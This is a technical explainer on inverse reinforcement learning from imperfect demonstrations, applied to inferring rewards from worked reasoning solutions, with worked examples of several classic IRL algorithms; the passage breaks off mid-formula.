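# Inverse reinforcement learning from non-optimal demonstrations of reasoning

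## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is a demonstration of reasoning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning concerned with inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalized it two years later. Economists use a related method, called revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. The agents in the older IRL literature are mostly drivers, helicopter pilots, robot operators and animals. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to written reasoning, using a worked solution to a problem to infer what its writer was trying to achieve.

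### One worked solution

A small example is a problem from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, with two dozen in each batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat? The collection's solution has three lines: four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 dozen make 96 cookies, and 96 cookies shared among 16 people make 6 each.

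In the first line, the author was presumably trying to get to 6, but someone who wanted only that could have written 4 × 2 × 12 / 16 = 6 and stopped. Maybe the author was writing for a child, or maybe the author just likes to keep every sum small enough to do in the head. We know part of the answer here because Cobbe and colleagues told their writers to explain their work as much as possible. A program given only the three lines would have to guess what the author was trying to do, and IRL is a systematic way of making that guess.

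The *state* is everything that bears on the next choice, which here means the problem and the lines already written. The *action* is the choice, here the next line. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes how the author tends to write, including any slips. The *demonstrator* (many papers say "expert") is the person or model whose behaviour researchers observe. A *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as the three lines about Beth.

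A *reward function* R scores each action in each state. To have some numbers, suppose R gives 1 to a line that states the correct final answer and 0 to every other line. The total reward of a demonstration with T actions is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 the three-line solution earns 0.9² = 0.81 and the one-line solution earns 1. With γ = 1 they earn the same. So the discount is already part of the theory about what the author wants, because impatience looks just like a taste for short solutions.

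Policies involve chance, so a policy is judged by its *expected total reward* J(π), the average of G over everything the policy might produce. The *value* of a state is the same average taken from that state onward. If the author gets the final division wrong one time in twenty and makes no other mistakes, then without discounting, the state "96 cookies so far" has a value of 0.95. If the page said 86 cookies instead and the author never rechecked earlier steps, the value would be 0.

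Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches for a policy that maximizes J. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from demonstrations. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define the problem as a decision process without a reward, a set of demonstrations, and an unobserved true reward. The task is to find a reward close to the true one.

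Demonstrations alone aren't enough to infer a reward function. Inferring one also requires a rule for how a reward function produces behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the *behavioural model* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), made the original and simplest choice by posing the problem as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Later authors loosened this assumption, most often by letting the demonstrator make random errors, but they usually still assume the demonstrator is close to optimal.

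### How near is near-optimal

Write J*(R) for the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve under R, and J^π(R) for what the demonstrator's policy π achieves. The demonstrator is *near-optimal* if

$$J^{*}(R) - J^{\pi}(R) \le \varepsilon,$$

where R is the true reward in both terms and ε is a small gap stated in advance. A demonstrator who falls short by more than ε is *non-optimal*, whether the cause is random slips or a settled bad habit. Lazzati and colleagues write the gap this way, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the same quantity in slightly different notation.

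The same demonstrations can be near-optimal under one true reward and far from optimal under another. Suppose a demonstrator solves 97 in 100 problems like Beth's, always in three lines. If the true reward is 1 for a correct final answer, with no discount, the best achievable is 1 and the demonstrator gets 0.97. The gap is 0.03, which is near-optimal for ε = 0.05. If the true reward also subtracts 0.1 for every line after the first, a perfect solver who writes one line still earns 1, but the demonstrator gets 0.77. The gap is then 0.23, which is not near-optimal for the same ε.

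The gap has the units of the reward, so doubling every score doubles the gap, and a value of ε is meaningless until someone fixes the scale. Kim and colleagues do so by requiring the scores to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. J averages over the situations a policy actually encounters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and requires its bound on the difference in value to hold from every state, including states the demonstrator rarely visits. A demonstrator who reasons excellently until the first mistake but cannot recover from it could pass the average test if mistakes are rare, but would fail the stricter one.

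The demonstrations alone don't determine the gap in either form, because both of its terms depend on the reward that IRL is supposed to find. The value of ε therefore has to be assumed or based on knowledge of the demonstrator's skill.

### Writing as a series of choices

So far an action has been a whole line. A language model writes in smaller units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and most of the recent work describes its output as a *token-level decision process*. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, a method for learning rewards from reasoning, give a typical version. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token on the end:

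$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

Transitions in text generation are *deterministic*, meaning that a given token in a given state always produces the same next state. All the randomness comes from the policy. In driving, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, because a car can skid and other drivers do unexpected things. An IRL method for driving may therefore have to estimate how the world responds to each action. This is unnecessary for text because the transition rule is known exactly.

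Text can't be removed from the state once it is written. An author who has written "86 cookies" by mistake can add a correction, but the wrong number stays in the state. There are also far too many states to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and any set of demonstrations includes almost none of them.

The remaining settings differ between papers. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses a discount of 1 and a reward that arrives only when the text ends. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) uses a fixed token budget and a reward of 0 or 1 for each token. The size of an action also varies. *CPGD* (2025) describes both a token-level process and a response-level one, in which the entire answer is a single action and the episode then ends. This choice determines which questions IRL can address. If the whole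 solution about Beth's cookies is one action, its author made only one decision, and the question about the first line can't be expressed in the model.

### Traces, answers and ways to score them

A *reasoning trace* is the written steps that precede a *final answer*, though some authors count the answer as the trace's last step. For Beth's problem, the final answer is 6 and the trace is the arithmetic leading up to it. A demonstration of reasoning is a trace together with its final answer, whether a person or a model wrote it.

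The most direct use of such demonstrations involves no reward at all. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers adjust a model so that it gives high probability to the tokens of the demonstrations, which amounts to maximising

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over the recorded text. The result is a policy. Every recorded token counts as the right one to write, so a false step in the demonstration is a target just like a sound one.

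Other kinds of training need a score. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the intermediate steps. In Beth's problem, a confused pupil could write "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies". This would get full marks under an outcome reward because 6 is the correct answer, but none under a process reward because adding four batches to two dozen makes no sense.

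Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a *verifier* exists, meaning an external check that says whether an answer is correct. All final answers in GSM8K are integers, so comparing two strings is enough. (Cobbe and colleagues use the word "verifier" differently, for a model they trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. In the vocabulary used here that is a learned reward, and it can be wrong in ways that a string comparison cannot.)

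Process rewards are harder to obtain, because string comparison can't determine whether a reasoning step is sound. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used human annotators. The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before that one were labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". This labelling is slow and requires people who can solve the problems. IRL is attractive for reasoning because it might produce step-by-step scores from good traces alone, without labels, if the demonstrators were as good as the method assumes.

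### Why infer an objective at all

The usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning starts from how bad people are at writing down objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) retells the story of King Midas and borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. "Full marks for reaching 6" has the same flaw, as the confused pupil shows. Driving poses a related problem. People can list what matters in a drive, but an encyclopedia entry on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is difficult to write down exactly how to trade those things off, and that engineers spend a lot of time tweaking the result. People who can't state the trade-off can often still drive well, so it makes sense to learn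 it from their driving.

Ng and Russell had another reason to want the reward and not just a copy of the behaviour. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy for one set of roads may be useless on another, but a correct account of good driving should still apply there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wants to teach will slow down, explain, and show where the spare beans are. Standard IRL doesn't account for this because it assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. This matters for worked solutions because the people who wrote GSM8K's solutions were told to explain as much as possible, which is closer to teaching than to simply doing the task.

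### Two purposes, and how wrong the reward may be

How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish two purposes. One is imitation, where the inferred reward is a tool for training a machine to behave as competently as the demonstrator. The other is learning what the demonstrator really wants. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) made much the same distinction, between learning a policy from an expert and learning the reward as a goal in itself.

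The two guesses about Beth's author give two rewards. One favors a correct answer that a child can follow, and the other favors a correct answer reached through sums small enough to do in the head. The three-line solution is the best thing to write under both. If the first reward is the true one and an IRL method returns the second, the mistake may not matter for imitation. A model trained on the second reward, and given problems much like Beth's, will write solutions much like the author's. If it doesn't, someone will notice, because people can read its output and a verifier can check the answers.

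The same mistake defeats the second purpose. Suppose a problem has tiny numbers and confusing wording. The small-sums reward is higher for a single terse line, but the true reward is higher for a paragraph that untangles the wording, so anyone who used the inferred reward to say what the author would want would be wrong. More solutions to problems like Beth's would not have exposed the error, because both rewards explain them equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity left after observing a policy does no harm if the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned in, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

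Most people who train language models on reasoning traces have the first purpose in mind. They rarely want only copies of the demonstrations, so this purpose is less forgiving than it seems. They want a model that solves problems the demonstrator couldn't, or that reaches the answer in fewer words. Wu and colleagues give the second aim as a reason to recover a reward, since training on that reward with an added length penalty might produce concise traces that are just as accurate. This works if the recovered reward tracks accuracy. If it instead favors length because the demonstrator was long-winded, the penalty will counteract it, and a shorter trace could easily be a worse one.

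## How does the method turn demonstrations into a reward?

Whether a recovered reward tracks accuracy or length depends on how the method turns demonstrations into scores. Five constructions cover most of the field, and researchers have built the language-model versions from them. Each construction needs a behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate find that most algorithms use optimality, Boltzmann rationality, or a version of maximum entropy. The constructions also differ in where they introduce the assumption that the demonstrator is good at the task.

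One small example works for all five. In 100 demonstrations on the same kind of problem, a solver chooses among three methods, picking A 80 times, B 15 times and C 5 times. The choice of method is the only action, so each demonstration is one step long and a method's value is just its reward.

### Optimality as a list of inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell took the demonstrator's policy π to be optimal. Writing this down requires the *action value* Q^π(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, in any state:

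$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s, a) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The reward is unknown, so Q is unknown too, but for a fixed policy Q is linear in the reward. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the constraints for a reward that depends only on the state. Write R as a list with one number per state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, and P_a for the same table when the agent takes action a everywhere. The state values are then (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the condition becomes

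$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

These are linear inequalities in R, so standard linear programming can solve them. R = 0 always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, and many other rewards satisfy them too. Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaker that chooses the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. They present this tie-breaker as a heuristic, and nothing in the demonstrations supports it.

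For the solver, the inequalities taken literally imply that A, B and C have equal rewards. A policy that uses all three methods is optimal only if all three are worth the same, since any time spent on a worse method lowers the total. It makes no difference that A is sixteen times as common as C in the 100 demonstrations. A researcher could instead declare "always A" to be the policy and discard the other 20 demonstrations as noise. That gives A ≥ B and A ≥ C, with no information about B against C or the size of either gap. The judgment about which demonstrations were mistakes would then come from the researcher rather than the method.

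A more recent way of writing the constraints puts the assumption about quality in one line. Up to a scaling factor, Kim and colleagues look for a reward R and a function v on states such that

$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] = J^{\pi}(R).$$

The inequalities make v(s) at least as large as the return of any policy from s. The equation then requires the demonstrator's return to equal v(s), so the permitted gap ε is zero.

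### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the demonstrator is trying "(without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward of a known form. They describe each state s by k *features* φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1 for things someone might care about. In driving, one feature could record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second could record whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) with unknown weights w.

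The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of the features it produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big], \qquad J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. Anyone who can match the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E can match the demonstrator's performance without ever learning w. If the match is only approximate, and the weights have length at most 1, then

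$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert.$$

The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε.

We can run the algorithm by hand on the solver, with one feature per method, so that μ_E = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). We start the list with "always C". The first weights are proportional to (0.80, 0.15, −0.95), and the best policy under them is "always A". With both policies on the list, the new weights are proportional to (−1, 2, −1). This reward ranks B first and A and C equally, because the demonstrator sometimes uses B and neither listed policy does. The algorithm adds "always B" and then stops, because the margin is zero. Choosing "always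 A", "always B" and "always C" with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 reproduces the demonstrator exactly.

The imitation is perfect, but under the last reward the algorithm used, the solver's favourite method scores no higher than its least favourite. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

Their guarantee is still fairly strong. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows only slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states, which would matter a lot for text. It does grow with 1/(1 − γ)², which is a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The demonstrator doesn't have to be skilled, because the guarantee is only that at least one policy on the list does about as well as the demonstrator or better. A person can then pick a policy from the list, which for the solver might well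 be "always A".

Anyone who treats the weights as a reward must again assume that the demonstrator is skilled. Each round chooses weights that score the demonstrator above the alternatives, which is reasonable only if the demonstrator really is better. This was true in Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128-by-128 grid, because they took the demonstrations from an optimal policy.

### Errors at an assumed rate

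The solver's 20 departures from A are a nuisance for the first two constructions. They are the main source of information for Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), who assume that the demonstrator picks better actions more often, by an exponential rule:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,b)}}.$$

Here Q* is the action value for someone who acts optimally from the next step onward. The *inverse temperature* β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α and describe it as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

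Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$Q^{*}(s,A) - Q^{*}(s,B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)}.$$

With β = 1, the solver's reward for method A is ln(80/15) = 1.67 higher than for B and ln(80/5) = 2.77 higher than for C. With β = 2, both gaps halve, to 0.84 and 1.39. Both sets of rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so the data determine the order of the methods, but the scale of the rewards depends on the choice of β.

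The reward's scale matters only when the reward is combined with another quantity, such as the length penalty that Wu and colleagues have in mind. Suppose method A produces long solutions, so a developer subtracts 1 from its reward. A's reward is then 0.67 above B's at β = 1 but 0.16 below it at β = 2. The choice of β therefore changes which method training favours, even though the demonstrations are the same.

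With this rule, Bayes' theorem turns the demonstrations into a probability distribution over rewards:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The *prior* P(R) expresses what the researcher believed about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, or one with peaks at both ends of the scale for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards. Ng and Russell's tie-breaker amounts to the first kind of prior. When the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, their algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

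A distribution also shows how uncertain the rewards remain after the demonstrations. With a flat prior and β = 1, the gap between A and C has a 95% chance of lying between about 2.0 and 3.9. This range is wide because the solver picked C only five times. The corresponding range for the gap between B and C is about 0.2 to 2.3, so the data only barely show which of the two is better. These ranges assume that β is known, and they are too narrow if it is a guess.

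In larger problems, the distribution can't be written out in full, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk through possible rewards and compares each candidate with the last. Every comparison needs the optimal policy for the candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation to find. PolicyWalk reduces this work by updating the previous optimal policy instead of starting again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead takes the random walk over action values and computes the reward from them, which makes each step much simpler.

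The model makes two assumptions about the quality of the demonstrations. First, under the exponential with its β, errors are random, and errors that lose more value are rarer. Second, because the exponent contains Q*, the model treats the demonstrator as weighing each option as if they would choose optimally at every later step. A solver who avoids method A because they tend to make mistakes in its algebra would therefore look the same as one who thinks A is a bad method.

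Ramachandran and Amir tested demonstrators who weren't fully optimal, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They stopped one learner before it reached the optimal policy, and gave another a planning horizon slightly too short for the problem. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is good evidence that the method tolerates small errors, including those caused by slightly short-sighted planning. But both demonstrators were close to optimal by design, so we can't learn much from these tests about how the method handles bad ones.

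### Probabilities over whole solutions

Applying the Boltzmann rule at each successive choice in a worked solution can make equally good solutions unequally likely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes. The first junction offers two roads, one of which forks again later. A driver who follows the Boltzmann rule at every junction takes the unforked route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, only because of where the forks are. Written solutions also branch often, since most steps can be phrased in several ways.

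Their remedy is to assign probabilities to whole paths. Let f_τ be the sum of the features along a path τ, and θ the reward weights. Then

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

The formula gives equally good paths equal probability. It comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Of the many distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average features, it is the one with the most *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Paths therefore differ in probability only as much as matching those features requires. The *partition function* Z(θ), a sum over every possible path, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

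To find the weights, we maximise the average log-probability of the m demonstrations. Writing f̃ for their average features,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\tau_i \mid \theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde{f} - \log Z(\theta).$$

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second,

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_{\tau} f_\tau\, e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau} = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau,$$

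and this is the average of the features under the model's own distribution. Therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta)}[f_\tau].$$

Each update raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the model predicts, and lowers it for whatever the demonstrator does less often. Learning stops when the demonstrator's averages match the model's predictions. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* replaces θ·f with a flexible function. If the reward is a neural network, f_τ becomes the derivative of the path's reward with respect to the network's parameters.

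The solver starts with all three weights at zero, so the model gives each method a probability of one third. The gradient is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) − (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) ≈ (0.47, −0.18, −0.28). A's weight rises and the other two fall until the model's probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If we fix A's weight at 0, B's ends at −1.67 and C's at −2.77. The partition function is then 1 + 0.1875 + 0.0625 = 1.25, which gives A a probability of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The gaps between the weights are the Boltzmann gaps for β = 1, because the formula fixes β at 1.

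The model's predicted distribution comes from a *soft-optimal* policy, one that maximises expected reward plus entropy. Maximum entropy assumes that the demonstrator follows such a policy. Under the recovered weights, the solver's average reward is −0.39 and the entropy of the solver's choices is 0.61, for a total of 0.22. Always choosing A gives a reward of 0 and an entropy of 0. The solver is therefore exactly optimal by the model's standard, and better than someone who always chooses A, despite earning 0.39 less than the best achievable average reward. The model treats the solver's 20 departures from A as a preference for variety. Kim and colleagues point out that fitting a likelihood in this way tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, even when it isn't optimal.

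Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose cars they tracked for twelve weeks. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann rule applied at each junction and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement in prediction is statistically significant but small. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the experiment couldn't check whether the method had found it.

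The 2008 formula is an approximation when transitions are random, and Brian Ziebart later replaced it with a version called maximum causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer call this the most popular formulation of IRL in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In text, where transitions are deterministic, the two versions give the same result.

### Why the partition function needs approximating

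The solver's partition function has three terms. In the taxi problem it has one for every route through a network of over 300,000 road segments, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the routes by working backward from the destination. At each segment they added up the exponentiated rewards of all ways to continue, using totals they had already computed for the next segments. A forward pass then gave the expected number of visits to each segment, which is enough to compute the gradient. They also restricted the sum to "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths". This saves time, but the model then compares drivers' routes only with sensible alternatives.

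The backward pass is efficient for routes because different routes pass through the same segments, so it can reuse results. With text, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state and there are no shared results to reuse. The number of states therefore grows as fast as the number of paths. For 100-token solutions, the sum needs a term for each of the roughly 10^470 possible texts.

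The usual way out is to sample. Draw n solutions from some policy q that is easy to sample from, and correct for how likely q was to write each one:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau_i}}}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

This estimate is right on average for any q that gives every solution some probability, but in practice it can be far off. Suppose q picks method C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. Ten draws have an 82% chance of all being C, which gives an estimate for Z of 0.064, about a twentieth of the true 1.25. In the rare cases when A is drawn, it contributes 100 before averaging, and the estimate is far too high. A good sampler has to resemble the distribution it is estimating, so it must already produce solutions roughly as the demonstrator does.

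### A reward from a classifier

Adversarial methods train such a sampler alongside the reward by alternating between two networks, a classifier D and a learner. The classifier estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner then changes its policy so that the classifier attributes more of its actions to the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm had the same structure. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the algorithm's search for weights as training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator from every policy found so far.

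Let ρ_E(s, a) be how often the demonstrator reaches state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted, and ρ_π(s, a) the same for the learner. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives the best possible classifier, and a reward follows from its log-odds:

$$D^{*}(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^{*}}{1 - D^{*}} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

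The log-odds are positive for methods the demonstrator picks more often than the learner does. Suppose the learner picks the solver's three methods equally often. The best classifier then gives A a probability of 0.71 of coming from the solver, B 0.31 and C 0.13. The rewards are the log-odds of these probabilities: 0.88, −0.80 and −1.90. The learner therefore shifts toward A. Once it picks A, B and C 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time, as the solver does, the best classifier gives every method 0.5, and all three rewards are zero.

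The simplest adversarial reward vanishes when training succeeds. This was not a problem for Ho and Ermon (2016), who wanted only a policy in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They proved that if nothing restricts the reward, finding one by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training on it leads to a policy whose frequencies ρ equal the demonstrator's. The reward's role is to make these frequencies equal, so an algorithm can match them directly without finding the reward. Their algorithm minimises a distance between ρ_π and ρ_E, with an optional bonus for entropy. (Their classifier has the labels the other way round, so the learner minimises log D.) *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) starts from the same objective.

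Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the reward as well. They built the learner's known policy into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \log D - \log(1 - D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Only f is left to learn. The learner trains on the log-odds, f − log π. Averaging −log π over its own choices gives their entropy, so the learner maximises expected f plus entropy, which is the soft-optimal objective again. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, so e^f equals the demonstrator's probabilities and f = log π_E. The reward f therefore remains even when the classifier can no longer tell the learner's choices from the demonstrator's. For the solver, f is −0.22 for A, −1.90 for B and −3.00 for C. The gaps from A to B and from A to C are 1.67 and 2.77,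 as before, and the method finds them without computing a partition function.

In tasks with more than one step, log π_E mixes what the demonstrator wants with how the training environment works. If a wall blocks the left-hand path, f penalises going left, even if going left would be fine without the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a correction built from a second function h:

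$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The paper shows that the recovered reward g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In one test, a reward was learned from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, and two of the robot's legs were then disabled. With the damaged body, a policy trained on g scored 130, well above the −59 of a policy copied from the intact robot but well below the 316 of a policy trained on the true reward.

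The proof also requires that chains of links connect every state to every other, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Text doesn't meet this condition. Each text has only one predecessor, so the only linked texts are those that are identical except for their last token. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a token-level reward recovered this way, even though transitions between texts are deterministic.

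Fu and colleagues also tried classifying whole trajectories instead of single steps, but the classifier overfitted and gave the learner a poor signal. On a simulated four-legged robot with all its legs working, the whole-trajectory version scored 461, the single-step version 1,239 and the demonstrator 1,538. This is a reason to prefer step-by-step scores for long solutions too, though controlling a robot is very different from writing a proof.

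These methods build their assumption about the demonstrations' quality into the labels. Fu and colleagues assume that a policy that is optimal in the soft sense produced the demonstrations. The classifier learns what is typical of the demonstrator, and the learner is rewarded for copying it, including any bad habits. Suppose the learner has found that A is best and uses it 98% of the time, with 1% each for B and C. The best classifier's log-odds are −0.20 for A and 1.61 for C, so training pushes the learner back toward C, the worst method, until it picks C 5% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

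The published tests couldn't show this problem because their demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, so a learner that copied them was copying good behavior. Ho and Ermon used nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, their learner matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while plain supervised imitation never got past 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Fu and colleagues' method did about as well as Ho and Ermon's on ordinary imitation.

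## Why must the demonstrator be close to optimal?

The classifier can't distinguish the solver's mistakes from the solver's preferences, and more demonstrations wouldn't help. Whether the five uses of method C were mistakes depends on what the solver wanted, which is what IRL is supposed to infer. Assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal removes this circularity, although some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the demonstrator is perfect.

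### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Suppose every action earns the same reward c. If all solutions have the same number of lines, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate call a reward *trivial* if it values all policies equally. But solutions usually differ in length, and then a nonzero constant reward isn't trivial. With c = 1 and no discount, the three-line solution to Beth's problem earns 3 and the one-line solution earns 1. The all-zero reward, which always satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, is trivial whatever the lengths.

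A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add its discounted change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole demonstration, almost all of the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is zero once the text has ended, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The demonstrator's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. Fu and colleagues built a correction of exactly this form from their function h.

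In Beth's problem, let the true reward be 1 for the correct final answer, with no discount. The table compares this reward with two shaped versions, on the correct solution and on one that has the error "86 cookies" in its second line and ends with the wrong answer.

| Reward | Correct solution, line by line | Solution with "86 cookies" |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Φ is 0.4 at "8 dozen", 0.8 at "96", 0 at "86" | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.4, 0 |
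| Φ is 0.4 at "8 dozen", 0.1 at "96", 0.9 at "86" | 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, −0.9 |

The totals are the same in every row, so all three rewards have the same optimal policies. The second row looks like a sensible process reward. The third gives the false multiplication a higher score than the true one, then subtracts those points at the end.

With text, a suitable Φ can divide a solution's total among its lines in any way, because each text has only one history. Random errors in the demonstrations don't resolve this ambiguity, since shaping lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in state s, which leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. We can learn from behaviour that one continuation is better than another from the same point, counting everything that follows, but not how much credit each line deserves. Step-by-step scores therefore require information from another source.

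The *feasible reward set* of an optimal demonstrator contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy π is optimal. We can write down all of its members. Choose any function V on states and any penalties ζ, and set

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a),$$

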